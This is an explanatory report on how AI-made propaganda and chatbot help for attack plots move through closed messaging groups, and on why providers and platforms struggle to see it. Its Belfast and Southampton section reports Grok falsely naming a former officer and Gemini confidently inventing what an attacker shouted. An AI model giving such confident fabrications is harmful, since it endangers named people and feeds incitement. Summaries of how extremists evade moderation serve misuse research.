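# Monitoring AI misuse when harmful content spreads in closed groups

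## Who can see what when AI output enters a closed group

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run AI models that answer requests from the public with text, images, audio or video. Most requests are harmless, but some users want propaganda, forged photographs or help with an attack. Misuse monitoring means finding and stopping those users.

A model provider, the organisation that runs the model, receives every request and produces every output, so it can record and search both. It can see almost nothing of what people do with an output afterwards. Many outputs end up in closed groups, meaning chats, servers and channels that outsiders cannot read unless someone lets them in. In *Your generative AI product is evolving fast*, written for the Tech Coalition, an industry alliance against child sexual exploitation online, Potapov warns company founders that their product may be one step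 in a chain they cannot see. In her example, an abuser writes a manipulative script with one company's text model, imitates a trusted person with a second company's voice tool and makes false evidence with a third company's image generator. Each company sees only its own part, which may look innocent.

How much anybody else can see depends on the kind of group.

### Three kinds of closed group

In the first kind, the messaging service cannot read the messages it carries because they are end-to-end encrypted. The sender's phone scrambles each message before sending it, and only the members' devices hold the keys to unscramble it. WhatsApp's *About end-to-end encryption* explains that the app does this automatically and changes the keys with every message. Signal works the same way, and WhatsApp uses its protocol.

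WhatsApp can see more about a group from the outside than Signal can. It knows the group's name, description, profile picture and members' phone numbers, and uses these to ban groups that it suspects of, for instance, sharing child sexual abuse material. It does not routinely log who messages whom, but can look this up once it has identified a problem. Signal has no record of which groups a user belongs to or of a group's title and picture. Signal's *Technology Preview* describes the system of anonymous credentials that makes this possible, in which a member's app proves to the server that its credential matches an encrypted entry without showing what the entry contains. Signal groups can hold 1,000 people. WhatsApp raised its limit to 1,024 in November 2022 (*Communities Now Available!*, 2022) and also lets organisers link several groups in one community.

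The second kind of group is closed to strangers, but the service can read its messages. Telegram's ordinary groups, which can have up to 200,000 members, are of this kind, despite the app's reputation for encryption. Their messages are encrypted only between the phone and Telegram's servers, and Telegram holds the keys. Telegram encrypts voice and video calls end to end, but the only written messages it encrypts this way are those in "secret chats" between two people. Secret chats are also awkward to start. *Telegram is not really an encrypted messaging app* (2024), a cryptographer's blog post, reports that starting one on an iPhone took at least four clicks, and that the chat then worked only if the other person was online.

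Telegram could read a group's messages, but it may not do so or help anyone who asks. It splits its keys between legal jurisdictions so that no single court can compel it to hand over messages. According to its FAQ, which carries a warning that parts may be outdated, Telegram has disclosed zero bytes of message data to third parties.

The chat service Discord is the other large example. Its communities, called servers, can each hold up to 25 million members, according to Discord's list of limits; a group direct message holds ten. Since March 2026 Discord has encrypted all voice and video calls end to end, except broadcasts on its "stage" channels. It can still read text messages and has no current plans to change that, because many of its features depend on readable text. As *Discord Unveiled* (2025) describes, the company leaves rules, behaviour and access largely to each server's own administrators.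 Extremists who set up their own server are therefore its first moderators.

These defaults change, sometimes toward more encryption and sometimes toward less. Meta removed end-to-end encryption from Instagram's direct messages on 8 May 2026, saying that few people had switched it on, according to The Next Web's *Discord now encrypts every voice and video call by default* (2026). The same month, Apple and Google announced that they were extending end-to-end encryption to conversations between iPhones and Android phones, according to The Record's *Discord migrates all users to end-to-end encryption by default*.

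Groups of the third kind are nominally private, but strangers can join once someone posts an invite link on a website or in another group. Most apps let administrators create these links. On Telegram, anyone with the link can join until an administrator revokes it, while Signal lets administrators require approval for each newcomer. Encrypted groups are just as exposed, so a stranger can read messages that the service itself cannot. *Characterizing Attention Cascades in WhatsApp Groups* (2019) studied 120 WhatsApp groups that the researchers had joined through such links.

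*TeleHunt* (2026), a study of cybercrime on Telegram, used a crawler that started from known communities and followed the links it found. When the crawler started from the open web, private communities made up 20 to 22% of the results. Communities that vet newcomers made up less than 3.6% in every crawler setup. These figures describe what a crawler can reach, as the study cautions, so the true share of vetted groups could be much larger.

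### One image, from request to screenshot

Suppose a user asks an image model for a realistic picture of a railway station on fire and says that it is for the cover of a thriller. The provider receives the request, knows which account sent it, and has the finished picture on its own machines. Nobody else knows anything yet. (If the user runs an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on a home computer, then no provider knows either.)

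When the user saves the picture to a phone, the provider may be able to detect the download, but it can't see what happens to the picture afterwards. The provider may have hidden a watermark in the pixels, a statistical pattern that a matching detector can recognise, or stored a signed record of origin in the file. Neither sends information back to the provider, so either helps only if someone later submits a copy for checking.

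The user then posts the picture in a group of forty people, with a caption calling it last night's attack and blaming a minority by name. The members see the picture, the caption and the poster's name. The AI provider sees none of this, so it misses the caption that turned a book cover into incitement. The messaging service could read the whole post on Discord or in a Telegram group, but not on WhatsApp or Signal, where the post is encrypted.

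Meta is both the AI provider and the messaging service when a member of a WhatsApp group uses Meta's AI model in the chat. Meta receives whatever members send to the model, but the rest of the conversation stays encrypted, so Meta cannot see the discussion around the request.

When a member forwards the picture to a second group on WhatsApp, the app adds one to a counter hidden inside the encrypted message. WABetaInfo's *How forwarding works on WhatsApp* explains that the counter records neither the previous sender nor the creator. After five forwards in a row, the app shows a double arrow and lets people pass the message to only one chat at a time. All of this happens on the phones. According to EFF, an American digital rights organisation, a forward looks the same as a new message to WhatsApp's server. Signal does even less with forwards, and its *Forward* describes the feature as a faster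 way to copy and paste. The second group therefore gets the picture without learning who made it.

Finally, someone in the second group takes a screenshot and posts it in a third. No app can reliably prevent this. Signal's *Screen Security* setting blocks screenshots only on the user's own phone, and Telegram says it cannot always detect them, let alone stop someone from photographing the screen with another camera. Because the screenshot is a new file, it loses any signed record in the old one, its forwarding counter starts at zero, and it keeps the caption only if the caption was in the frame.

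| Step | Model provider | Messaging service | Group members | Outside investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and output | Account, request and image | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Download | At most, that it happened | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Post on WhatsApp or Signal | Nothing | An encrypted message; WhatsApp also knows the members' numbers and the group's name | Image, caption, poster | Nothing without a way in |
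| Post on Discord or in a Telegram group | Nothing | Image, caption, poster | Image, caption, poster | Nothing without a way in |
| Forward to a second group | Nothing | WhatsApp and Signal: another encrypted message. Discord and Telegram: the content | Image, but not necessarily its creator | Nothing without a way in |
| Screenshot in a third group | Nothing | The same as for any new post | A new image without its history | Nothing without a way in |

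An outside investigator can see into a closed group only through its members. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal group safety* reminds journalists that encryption cannot protect them from people they have invited, and an investigator can become one of those people. For *Networks in a World Unknown* (2020), a study of public WhatsApp groups in the Venezuelan refugee crisis, researchers joined each group from two phones with separate accounts and ran a script every few hours to collect the messages.

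Group members can also share material themselves. *WhatsApp Explorer* (2024) is a tool that lets volunteers donate their chats, including forwarding counts, to researchers. A member can also report a message to the service, and the app then passes it to human reviewers. ProPublica's *How Facebook Undermines Privacy Protections for Its 2 Billion WhatsApp Users* examined this exception to WhatsApp's promise that chats are unreadable. Each of these routes depends on someone in the group being willing to share material or careless with a link.

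### Why fragmentation matters even without encryption

Researchers struggle to follow Telegram groups even though these are not end-to-end encrypted, so encryption is only one obstacle to monitoring. *Group Dynamics in Far-Right Telegram Communities* (Schwertberger, 2026) reports on discussions from 155 German-speaking groups with between 34 and about 10,000 members. Many of the groups that Schwertberger's team captured in 2024 had disappeared a few months later, because administrators deleted them or Telegram banned them. Keyword searches found loud, well-known communities but mostly missed small ones that use coded language. German law also limits what researchers may collect, even from groups that are technically public.

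Closed groups are hard to monitor in large part because they can be small. In *One Style Does Not Regulate All* (2024), a study of how administrators moderate WhatsApp groups, private groups of friends had 20 participants on average, while groups offering services such as immigration advice had 320. The sample was tiny (ten groups of friends and six for services), but the problem doesn't depend on the exact averages. If an audience of 1,000 is split into fifty groups of 20 instead of gathered in one, an investigator who gets into one group sees only a fiftieth of the audience.

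Copies also lose their connection to each other. Poynter (2018) reported that fact-checkers in Brazil saw people save images to their phones and send them again as new, which removed WhatsApp's "forwarded" label. In *Don't Break the Chain*, Melo, Hoseini and colleagues (2024) collected about 10 million messages from 1,101 public groups on Brazilian politics and looked for duplicates of content that WhatsApp had labelled "forwarded many times" at least once. They found that 59% of those duplicates did not carry the label, so counting labels would have missed them.

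Forwarding labels are also rare. Among the chats that Indian and Brazilian volunteers gave to *WhatsApp Explorer*, only about 1% of messages were frequently forwarded, and the great majority were not forwards at all. Neither dataset focuses on extremists, who may forward more or less than other people. Still, a monitoring scheme that checks only messages that have gone viral would miss nearly everything in ordinary chats.

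People also move between apps. Schwertberger notes that extremists use different platforms for different purposes. An AI working group at GIFCT (2025), the technology industry's forum against terrorist use of its services, reached a similar view. It said that threats often span several services, and that privacy concerns and the limits of each platform make it hard to follow a user from one to the next. If the burning station passes from Discord to Telegram to WhatsApp, Discord and Telegram could each read their own copy, but neither would know about the other's. Removing encryption from WhatsApp would add a third partial view without connecting the three.

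### Four questions for detection

"Detecting AI misuse" can mean several different things, and much confusion comes from treating them as one. For any item found in a closed group, there are four things to ask:

1. Did an AI model make it?
2. Whose model was it?
3. Which account requested it?
4. Is someone using it to cause harm?

In the burning station example, a general detector of AI images might establish only that the picture is synthetic. A provider's watermark detector could also show that the picture came from that provider's model. If the detector finds nothing, the picture may still have come from a different company's model, or a screenshot may have damaged the mark. To identify the account, the provider would normally need to match the picture against its output log, the stored record of what its model returned and to whom. Even a perfect match identifies only the person who asked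 for the picture. Someone else may have written the caption, and the picture may have passed through a dozen people before a copy surfaces.

Identifying the model and account behind the picture doesn't settle whether there is any harm. Both would be the same if the user had really put the picture on a thriller. A genuine photograph of an old fire, posted with the same caption, would be just as dangerous without involving AI. A member who reports the post as incitement can therefore be right without knowing where the picture came from.

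The provider's own traffic has the opposite weakness. The provider knows which model and account produced an output, but has to infer the harm using a usage-side classifier, a program that scores requests and outputs for signs of misuse. Some requests make the harm clear, but others don't. In Potapov's example of a blackmailer, a text model can write persuasive messages for sexual extortion without producing anything explicit enough to trigger a filter, because the harm depends on whom the blackmailer sends them to. Unless someone passes a copy of the messages between the provider and the victim, the provider won't know who was threatened and the victim won't know which account was used.

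## AI-made propaganda and mobilisation in closed groups

Researchers have four main ways to find out what circulates in closed groups, and each misses different people.

The most systematic method is donation, in which researchers ask ordinary users for copies of their group chats, and software removes names and phone numbers and blurs faces before storing anything. Donors choose which groups to share, so someone who belongs to a family chat, a cricket chat and a militant chat will probably withhold the militant one. A sample can also leave out a whole community. *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp* (Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues, 2025) uses viral messages collected from 31 villagers in the Indian state of Jharkhand, 74 students in Indonesia and 75 people in Colombia. All 31 villagers were Hindu men, although many Muslims live in the village and some of the misinformation in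 the donated chats attacked Muslims.

Researchers can also join closed groups through invite links, as Remiro Soriano (2026) did in *Inside the Discord Server*, with jihadist-themed Discord servers whose links circulated mainly on TikTok. This method works for groups that welcome strangers but hardly at all for groups that vet them. It also misses speech and anything members delete. In these servers, users moved to voice channels because they thought automated detection worked less well there, and one user offered to "clean" the server of old messages.

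Police officers and private monitoring firms sometimes keep up a false identity for months, which can get them into groups that vet newcomers. Their reports are good evidence that something exists, but poor evidence of how common it is, because they pick groups they already suspect and publish what is striking.

Finally, police who seize and unlock a phone can read its chats, including end-to-end encrypted ones, though disappearing messages may be gone by then. The phone's owner is someone the police already suspected, and so is probably more dangerous than the average member of the same groups. Court files are therefore more useful for studying attack plots, including those where the plotter consulted a chatbot, than for measuring propaganda.

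All four methods still require someone to decide whether AI made a given item. Researchers often judge this by eye, so their counts probably miss the most convincing fakes. *The Use of AI by Extremist Actors on Social Media* (2026), by the German counter-radicalisation organisation Violence Prevention Network, describes its example images only as "presumed" to be AI-made.

### Viral messages in Uttar Pradesh

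*Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, 2025) is a much larger donation study from northern India. It analysed more than 5 million messages from 5,953 WhatsApp groups, which 3,500 people in the state of Uttar Pradesh donated between October 2023 and June 2024. The survey team picked ten districts at random and ten villages in each, then recruited people until the sample matched the census on age, caste and religion, but did not try to balance men and women. The donation tool accepted only reasonably active groups with more than five participants, and the median group had 104 members, so the findings apply more to large community groups than to small groups of friends.

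A professional fact-checker labelled the 2,019 items from the last three months of 2023 that WhatsApp had marked "forwarded many times". About a fifth (401) were misinformation, 111 were hate speech and 116 were political propaganda. Most of the rest were harmless things like adverts, religious posts and good-morning greetings.

The researchers then estimated how far each kind of message had travelled. They could see when an item appeared in each donated group, but not where it had come from. They used perceptual hashes, short fingerprints that stay nearly the same after small changes such as compression, to recognise altered copies of an image or video. They assumed that the likelihood of a group having received an item from another group fell exponentially with the time since the item had appeared there. They could see only about 2% of the groups in the area, so they fitted the fragments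 to a simple tree model in which every group passes the item to *b* others for *h* rounds.

| Type of message | Groups that each group passes it to (*b*) | Rounds (*h*) | Groups in the last round (roughly *b* to the power *h*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 3.82 | 4.92 | 730 |
| Hate speech | 3.78 | 4.89 | 670 |
| Misinformation | 3.68 | 4.86 | 560 |
| Harmless but viral | 3.47 | 4.77 | 380 |
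| Unlabelled | 2.85 | 4.50 | 110 |

The small differences in *b* compound with every round. Liu and colleagues estimate that harmful messages reach about five times as many people as normal ones.

That comparison exaggerates how many more people the harmful messages reached, because the fact-checker had labelled only items that were already viral, while most of the unlabelled ones were not. In a fairer comparison, the harmful messages reached nearly twice as many people as harmless viral ones. Even this estimate depends heavily on the model. In tests on simulated messages that spread only briefly, the method overestimated the number of rounds by 17 to 25%, and the real messages seem to have spread over even fewer rounds. However, the ranking in the table stayed the same when the researchers assumed that they had seen anything from 1% to 5% of groups.

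Nearly nine in ten of the hateful and propaganda items were videos, but the video format by itself explains little of their spread. Being a video added only 0.04 to *b*, compared with 0.38 for hateful content.

The fact-checker labelled harm, not origin, so none of these figures shows how much of the material was AI-made. The same is true of the misinformation rates that Garimella and colleagues found among viral messages, which were over 25% in India, 30% in Indonesia and 10% in Colombia. Some of that misinformation kept circulating after fact-checkers had debunked it, and hardly any group members challenged it. All the donated messages also date from 2024 or earlier. AI video has become much easier to make since then, so even a careful count of AI items in these chats would be a poor guide to what circulates now.

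### Islamic State supporters

Sympathisers of Islamic State and al-Qaeda took up generative AI early. In February 2024, GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, described TikTok videos in which SpongeBob and well-known YouTubers appeared to sing *nasheeds*, religious chants that jihadist groups use as battle songs (GNET, 2024).

The clearest case of AI-made propaganda in a closed group comes from Rocket.Chat, a program that lets a group run its own chat server. Bolpagni describes a user on Islamic State's Rocket.Chat server who posted ten AI-assisted propaganda videos styled as television news. In *Caliphate AI*, Thakkar and Speckhard found supporters using chatbots, image generators and audio generators, and thought the main gains were speed and lower cost.

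Ayad (2026), in *Coordinating Through Chaos*, reports on 500 accounts, channels and websites that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank, followed for a month from December 2025. Forty-five of these were on messaging apps: 15 on WhatsApp, 15 on Telegram, and 15 on SimpleX and Element, two smaller encrypted apps. Ayad notes that supporters have used AI to turn written texts into audio, make newscasts and recreate dead ideologues in new videos, but he gives AI little space in his account of the network as a whole. Much of what drew large audiences was old, authentic material, such as ten-year-old Islamic State videos that had hundreds of thousands of views on TikTok.

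Supporters use the messaging apps mostly to distribute material and survive bans. One WhatsApp channel posts official news to more than 5,000 subscribers and keeps a backup channel with another 2,000. A 251-member WhatsApp group mixes daily religious encouragement with clips of fighters. On Telegram, organisers sort volunteers into "battalions" that flood the comment sections of X, Facebook and YouTube. Some SimpleX and Element channels offer attack instructions and advice on avoiding the authorities, and their users seem to face little risk of removal. Ayad does not describe any of those instructions as AI-made.

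The largest Telegram channel in the sample had more than 286,000 subscribers, but many of them may never have asked for Islamic State news. It seems to have been a channel about the life of a married Muslim couple until a pro-Islamic State news outlet took it over in October 2025. Ayad's team found the channels by following links from public accounts, so the sample leaves out groups that do not advertise themselves.

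AI is far more prominent on open platforms. ISD's *Generation 'Slop Jihad'* (2026) documents 150 videos made wholly or partly with AI, from 71 TikTok accounts. They had more than 5.4 million views in total, about 36,000 per video. The makers insert terrorists into popular templates, showing attackers dancing in unison or sitting in the stands at a football match. They also show the organiser of the 2019 Easter bombings in Sri Lanka, which killed 269 people, painting churches and playing the piano. Some jihadist groups have called using AI an obligation and asked supporters to use it responsibly, but these young users ignore that request.

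ISD sorts the people who make these videos into committed jihadists, fans of mass killers who want to taunt Christians, and trolls who will post anything that gets attention. Many of the makers do not really support Islamic State. One committed account posted 25 cartoon versions of official Islamic State material, which drew more than 137,000 views. ISD thinks the cartoon style helps such videos get past moderation but does not know why. A possible reason is that redrawn frames no longer match the fingerprints of known videos.

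The makers celebrate past violence and generally do not call for more. Neither Ayad nor ISD connects an AI-made item to an attack.

### Teenagers on Discord

Some young people also find closed groups through TikTok. Between September and December 2025, Remiro Soriano collected about 700 messages from Discord servers that mixed gaming with jihadist themes. About 200 contained explicit extremist content. Some members were minors, including a 15-year-old.

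Official propaganda circulated in the servers, but members made much of the material themselves. Remiro Soriano compares their exchanges to children swapping trading cards in a playground. The servers also had ranks, weekly events and team games in which an absent player let the others down. A teenager who left would lose friends as well as an ideology. When members deleted a server to avoid moderation, or Discord removed one, they started another.

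Remiro Soriano saw no planning of attacks, but she found early signs of radicalisation, as the group confirmed grievances and treated violence as normal. She does not say that the memes and edited videos were made with AI, and ordinary editing software could have produced them. The study is good evidence of how a closed group holds on to its young members, but it provides almost no evidence about AI.

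### The same tool for different purposes

VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026) summarises a comparison that Macdonald and Czerwinsky published through the Christchurch Call, an initiative of governments and technology companies against terrorist content online. The comparison covers four kinds of threat actor: Salafi-jihadists, the extreme right, incels and other violent misogynists, and networks that researchers call nihilistic, which celebrate violence for its own sake. All four use AI to make and edit images and videos, but for different reasons.

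The jihadist images mostly avoid gore, which might trigger moderation, and human faces, which Salafi Islam forbids depicting. They show lions, horsemen, masked fighters or people at prayer, usually with a *nasheed* or another cue so that followers understand them. Some makers hide the message by using AI interior-design programs to create a luxurious room with propaganda on its television, or by turning a leader's face into a landscape that viewers have to decipher.

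This is hard to reconcile with the TikTok videos of attackers dancing and playing the piano, which are meant to show the attackers' faces. The two studies probably looked at different people. Someone who cares about Salafi rules on images has little in common with a teenager who collects material about mass murderers, even if both post Islamic State flags.

Some extreme-right AI images blend Christian and Nazi symbols or turn Holocaust denial into memes. Others put terrorists into cute scenes, such as the Christchurch mosque attacker on a child's pink bicycle, often with the number of people he killed written across the picture. The humour trivialises the killings and makes the posts harder for moderators to recognise. Far-right activists also use AI to make more respectable-looking material. Violence Prevention Network describes a German Instagram account with 24,000 followers that shows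 proud blond families and threatening migrants. An online shop sells the designs as stickers, so the images can also spread offline.

Crude AI memes are also common in nihilistic communities, and some members make more lifelike videos. *Close to the Edge*, by the network-monitoring company Graphika, found that these members relied heavily on OpenAI's video generator Sora to glorify mass shooters until OpenAI announced that it would shut Sora down.

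An AI-made video of a murderer at a football match could come from a jihadist, a neo-Nazi, a fan of killers or a bored troll. All of them might send the provider much the same request, and if the provider does not recognise the face, the request looks like one for any other football video. An observer would learn more about the video's purpose from the closed group where it ends up than from the video itself.

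Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026), in the second part of the series, argue that much of this material falls below the thresholds of existing moderation, which looks for well-known names and slogans, weapons, attack planning or open incitement. Propaganda showing a masked rider beside a lion, for example, contains none of these. Czerwinsky and Macdonald want developers to test their models against the habits of particular movements instead of one broad category of "violent extremist content", and to share warning signs with platforms.

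### Southport, 2024

Riots would be the most serious result of AI-made propaganda. The best-known example is the unrest in Britain after a 17-year-old stabbed three girls to death in Southport on 29 July 2024. A video from the London School of Economics makes the causal claim in its title, *How fake AI images sparked the Southport riots* (2025).

The research behind such claims is mostly about the algorithms that choose which posts people see. Buarque (2025) writes in *The Weaponisation of AI* that artificial intelligence "played a key role" in the riots, but she largely means these algorithms. A related study published by LSE looked at 622 posts, according to The Independent. Posts that pictured racist conspiracy theories, such as the idea that elites are deliberately replacing white populations, got about 30% more amplification than other posts, judging by their views relative to their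 likes, shares and comments. That category includes any image or video of such a theory, whether or not AI made it, so the 30% is a finding about X's recommendations and not about image generators.

The evidence for false rumours, which can spread without pictures, is better. People on X spread the false story that the attacker was a Muslim asylum seeker, as well as the idea that a civil war was coming. GNET (2024) found a post with over 1.8 million views in which a far-right account claimed that "globalists" had given counter-protesters guns for a Muslim uprising.

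Alliance4Europe's *The International Far-Right's Impact on the UK Southport Riots* examined the first three days and found that only six of the top 20 Telegram channels spreading content about the riots were based in the UK. People running channels abroad can spread anger, but they are less likely to know which street to meet in. On the British side, *From Disinformation to Violence*, from the Singaporean institute RSIS, describes people who spread disinformation and were connected through Telegram chats about subjects such as football hooliganism and conspiracy theories. These chats already had members, which may have mattered more than anything a new image could add.

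*Weaponising the Far-Right Narrative in Response to the Post-Southport Unrest in 2024* (2026) argues that government, media and campaigners adopted the far-right explanation of the riots quickly, on limited evidence and with a loose definition of "far-right". If that is correct, giving AI images the leading role is even less justified. Counting posts on X cannot show whether the images circulated before the first crowds gathered or whether people in those crowds saw them, and both must be true for the images to have sparked the riots.

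### Southampton and Belfast, 2026

AI played a larger and better documented part in the disorder of June 2026. *From posts to protests* (O'Connor, Manzi and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) examines two outbreaks. In Southampton, people rioted after a court sentenced Henry Nowak's murderer. Police had handcuffed Nowak as he lay dying. In Belfast, riots followed a stabbing on 8 June.

AI contributed in two ways. First, people used it to make images. Eye-catching AI posters advertised protests in Belfast that later became riots, and memes called on the city's nationalist and Loyalist "clans" to unite against migrants. In the Southampton case, someone edited a still from the police footage so that an officer's hand looked like a claw. Politicians and influencers in Britain and the United States shared the image widely, alongside threats to police and calls for protests.

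Second, chatbots invented facts. Grok, X's chatbot, wrongly named a former officer as one of the police at Nowak's arrest. She had left the force more than a year before his death, and she told the BBC that threats of violence had driven her into hiding. In Belfast, a far-right group published screenshots that appeared to show it giving Google's Gemini the audio from the stabbing video and asking what the attacker was shouting. The audio was very poor, but Gemini gave a confident answer, which people used to justify calls for action against the city's Muslims.

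The other parts of the mobilisation worked much as they had in 2024. The far-right activist Tommy Robinson posted about the Belfast attack on X at 23:39 that night and put an identical post on Telegram a minute later. The X post got 7 million views and the Telegram post got 20,000. White nationalist "Active Clubs" tried to rally support on Discord. Posts on X calling for "remigration", meaning mass deportation, rose from 58,384 in the whole of May to 87,429 in the first two weeks of June.

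O'Connor and colleagues conclude that generative AI is now a core tool of anti-migrant mobilisation. Their examples show that activists use it routinely, but their statistics are counts of political phrases on X, not of AI-made items. The most provocative material in both cities was also genuine footage, of a dying man in handcuffs and of a stabbing. A competent volunteer could have designed the posters without AI, though perhaps not as quickly.

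The chatbot errors are the newer problem, because a chatbot could produce a falsehood without anyone intending it. A provider's classifier monitoring chatbot use would also have had little to flag, since asking what a man in a recording is shouting and asking for a poster for a lawful protest are both normal requests.

### Does AI-made material bring people onto the streets?

New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ (2024), quoted Rita Katz, whose SITE Intelligence Group monitors extremists, as calling AI a "gift" to terrorists. She was right about production, since two years later supporters of almost every violent movement make AI images and videos without needing money or skill. People who take the alarmed view can also point to Belfast, where an AI poster was visibly followed by a protest and then a riot, and argue that closed groups may hide many more such sequences.

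Even if all of that is true, AI may not have changed how many people turned up. Views on TikTok do not measure persuasion, and many people who watch a video of a terrorist dancing presumably find it funny and keep scrolling. Everyone else has the same generators, so extremists' output competes for attention with a large amount of other AI content. Neves (2026), in *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms*, finds that extremists are increasingly adopting AI but that cybercriminals cause the most sophisticated harms, although he warns that the distinction between the two groups is weakening.

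On the present evidence, the sceptics have the stronger case about images. Researchers have often documented AI-made propaganda, but none of the studies here compares people who saw it with similar people who did not. The sceptics' case is weaker for closed groups, where evidence may be lacking only because nobody looked for it. Timestamps in donated chats from Belfast could show whether the posters reached private groups before the crowds formed. Researchers would still have to work out whether a plain text message with the same time and place would have brought out fewer people.

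## Attack plots in which chatbots were used

Attack planning can leave firmer evidence of AI's role than the Belfast riots did. When someone asks a chatbot for help with an attack, the question and the answer are both in writing, and police may later find them on the suspect's phone or get them from the provider. In Belfast, nobody can say how many people came out because of an AI-made poster, since every rioter also had other reasons.

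### Plots in Europe and North America

In late August 2026, police in Montreal arrested a teenager suspected of planning a school attack for ideological reasons. They have released few details but allege that the teenager used AI in the planning. *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), a study by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, opens with this arrest. ICCT has identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025.

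The researchers studied operational use, meaning help with preparing or carrying out violence, and excluded the many militants and sympathisers who use AI only for propaganda. They analysed twelve violent plots that a chatbot supported. The count of eleven covers plots since the start of 2025 that involved any generative AI, so a single chatbot plot from before 2025 could account for the difference.

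A dataset like this can include a plot only if investigators discover the chatbot use and someone makes it public. Police may withhold such details until a trial, or never look for them, so the true number is probably higher than eleven. The known cases probably also overrepresent careless plotters, who used an ordinary account and left the conversation on their phone.

In *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, Broekaert and Webber (2025) examined documented plots and, as the title suggests, found many more involving AI that year. According to Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026), the plotters in their cases used AI to learn and plan faster, picture how an attack might go, and get step-by-step guidance.

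The number of plots involving chatbots has risen, but this doesn't show that chatbots have made plotters more dangerous. Plotters use the same tools as everyone else, so as more people use chatbots, more plots will involve them. Police have also learned to check for chatbot use. *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11* (Cook, 2026) reports that Europol, the EU's police agency, recorded 45 terrorist attacks in ten EU countries in 2025, about half of them foiled or failed. Europol's figures aren't directly comparable with ICCT's, because the two use different definitions and Europol keeps no statistics on nihilistic violence. Still, a total of eleven plots across two continents in almost two years suggests that known chatbot use remains the exception.

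### Las Vegas, New Delhi and Pirkkala

On 1 January 2025, a man parked a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, activated an explosive device inside it and shot himself before the device went off. He had used ChatGPT to prepare, according to The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025), which summarises a report by the monitoring organisation MEMRI.

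Monitoring closed groups would be a poor way to catch a man like this, because someone who acts alone has no need to share a chatbot's answers. The useful evidence would be on his devices and in OpenAI's records. But we can't tell from his use of ChatGPT whether anyone at OpenAI had read his conversations before the attack. Police can find a chat on a dead man's phone, and a provider can search its records once it has his name, even if neither noticed anything in time. Prevention depends on reading the conversations earlier, as OpenAI did when it closed the Tumbler Ridge school shooter's account months before that attack.

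MEMRI's report also describes an Israeli teenager who consulted ChatGPT before walking into a police station with a blade and trying to stab an officer. Because a stabbing requires almost no technical knowledge, a filter that looks for weapons instructions could miss a conversation like his, even if he had made his intention obvious.

McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, reports that Tech Against Terrorism, which tracks terrorists' use of the internet, found that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. The attack falls outside ICCT's two regions, so it would not appear in the count of eleven. One member of a cell can ask the question and pass the answer to the others, in a chat or in person. The provider's records would identify the account that asked but not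 the people who received the answer.

Only the Finnish case has a clear link to closed groups. In 2025 a 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at his school. Cook reports that he allegedly shared a "manifesto" in WhatsApp groups, filmed the attack on Snapchat and asked on social media for someone to save the video for him until his release. According to an EU document on the threat of nihilistic extremist violence, he wrote in the manifesto that he wanted to do something "significant" and "exciting", and the attack had no stated political motive.

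Cook doesn't name the town or any chatbot, but the details match the attack in Pirkkala. According to *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), an article from the German broadcaster DW, the Pirkkala attacker wrote his manifesto with ChatGPT's help. If both accounts are right, a manifesto written with a chatbot's help ended up in encrypted groups, where WhatsApp could not read it.

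How useful that would have been as a warning depends on when the boy shared the manifesto and what he asked ChatGPT to do, and neither is clear from the two accounts. Any member of those groups could have raised the alarm if he shared it well before the attack, but hardly anyone would have had time if he posted it on his way to school. A request to write a declaration of an attack is an obvious warning, but many teenagers might ask ChatGPT to tidy up the grammar in a few gloomy paragraphs about boredom and wanting to matter.

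### Boko Haram's AI units

Lone attackers leave little evidence beyond what is on their devices. The best evidence on how an organisation uses chatbots comes from Boko Haram, whose insurgency began in north-eastern Nigeria in 2009. The conflict has killed about 43,000 people, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. The movement has two rival factions, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is aligned with Islamic State, and a group usually called JAS, from the initials of its Arabic name.

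Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge University researcher who has studied the conflict for almost a decade, conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of the two factions. They included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, according to ADF Magazine. Her study came out in July 2026. Until then, researchers had mostly inferred jihadists' use of AI from traces in internet forums and Telegram groups, according to France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026). Most had concluded that jihadists used AI largely for propaganda. Relying on those traces may have led them to that conclusion, since propaganda is the part of a group's work that it wants outsiders to see.

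Juelich's interviewees described much more organised use of chatbots. Both factions had set up AI units behind the front line, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, and ASIS International puts their size at five to 20 people. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools. They passed questions up to a commander or to the unit, whose members consulted a chatbot and sent back advice. The units also trained commanders and managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

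Former ISWAP members said that foreign trainers linked to Islamic State visited repeatedly between 2023 and 2025, bringing laptops and demonstrating chatbots on a big screen. One session drew between 30 and 50 leaders and selected fighters. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) reports that a former commander said he first saw OpenAI's logo at that session. JAS received its training through different jihadist contacts. Juelich thinks that knowledge of AI now spreads through the same channels that earlier carried weapons skills and drone tactics between armed groups. She also thinks other Islamic State affiliates have probably had similar training, but she infers this from how Islamic State runs its provinces, not from interviews with the affiliates' members.

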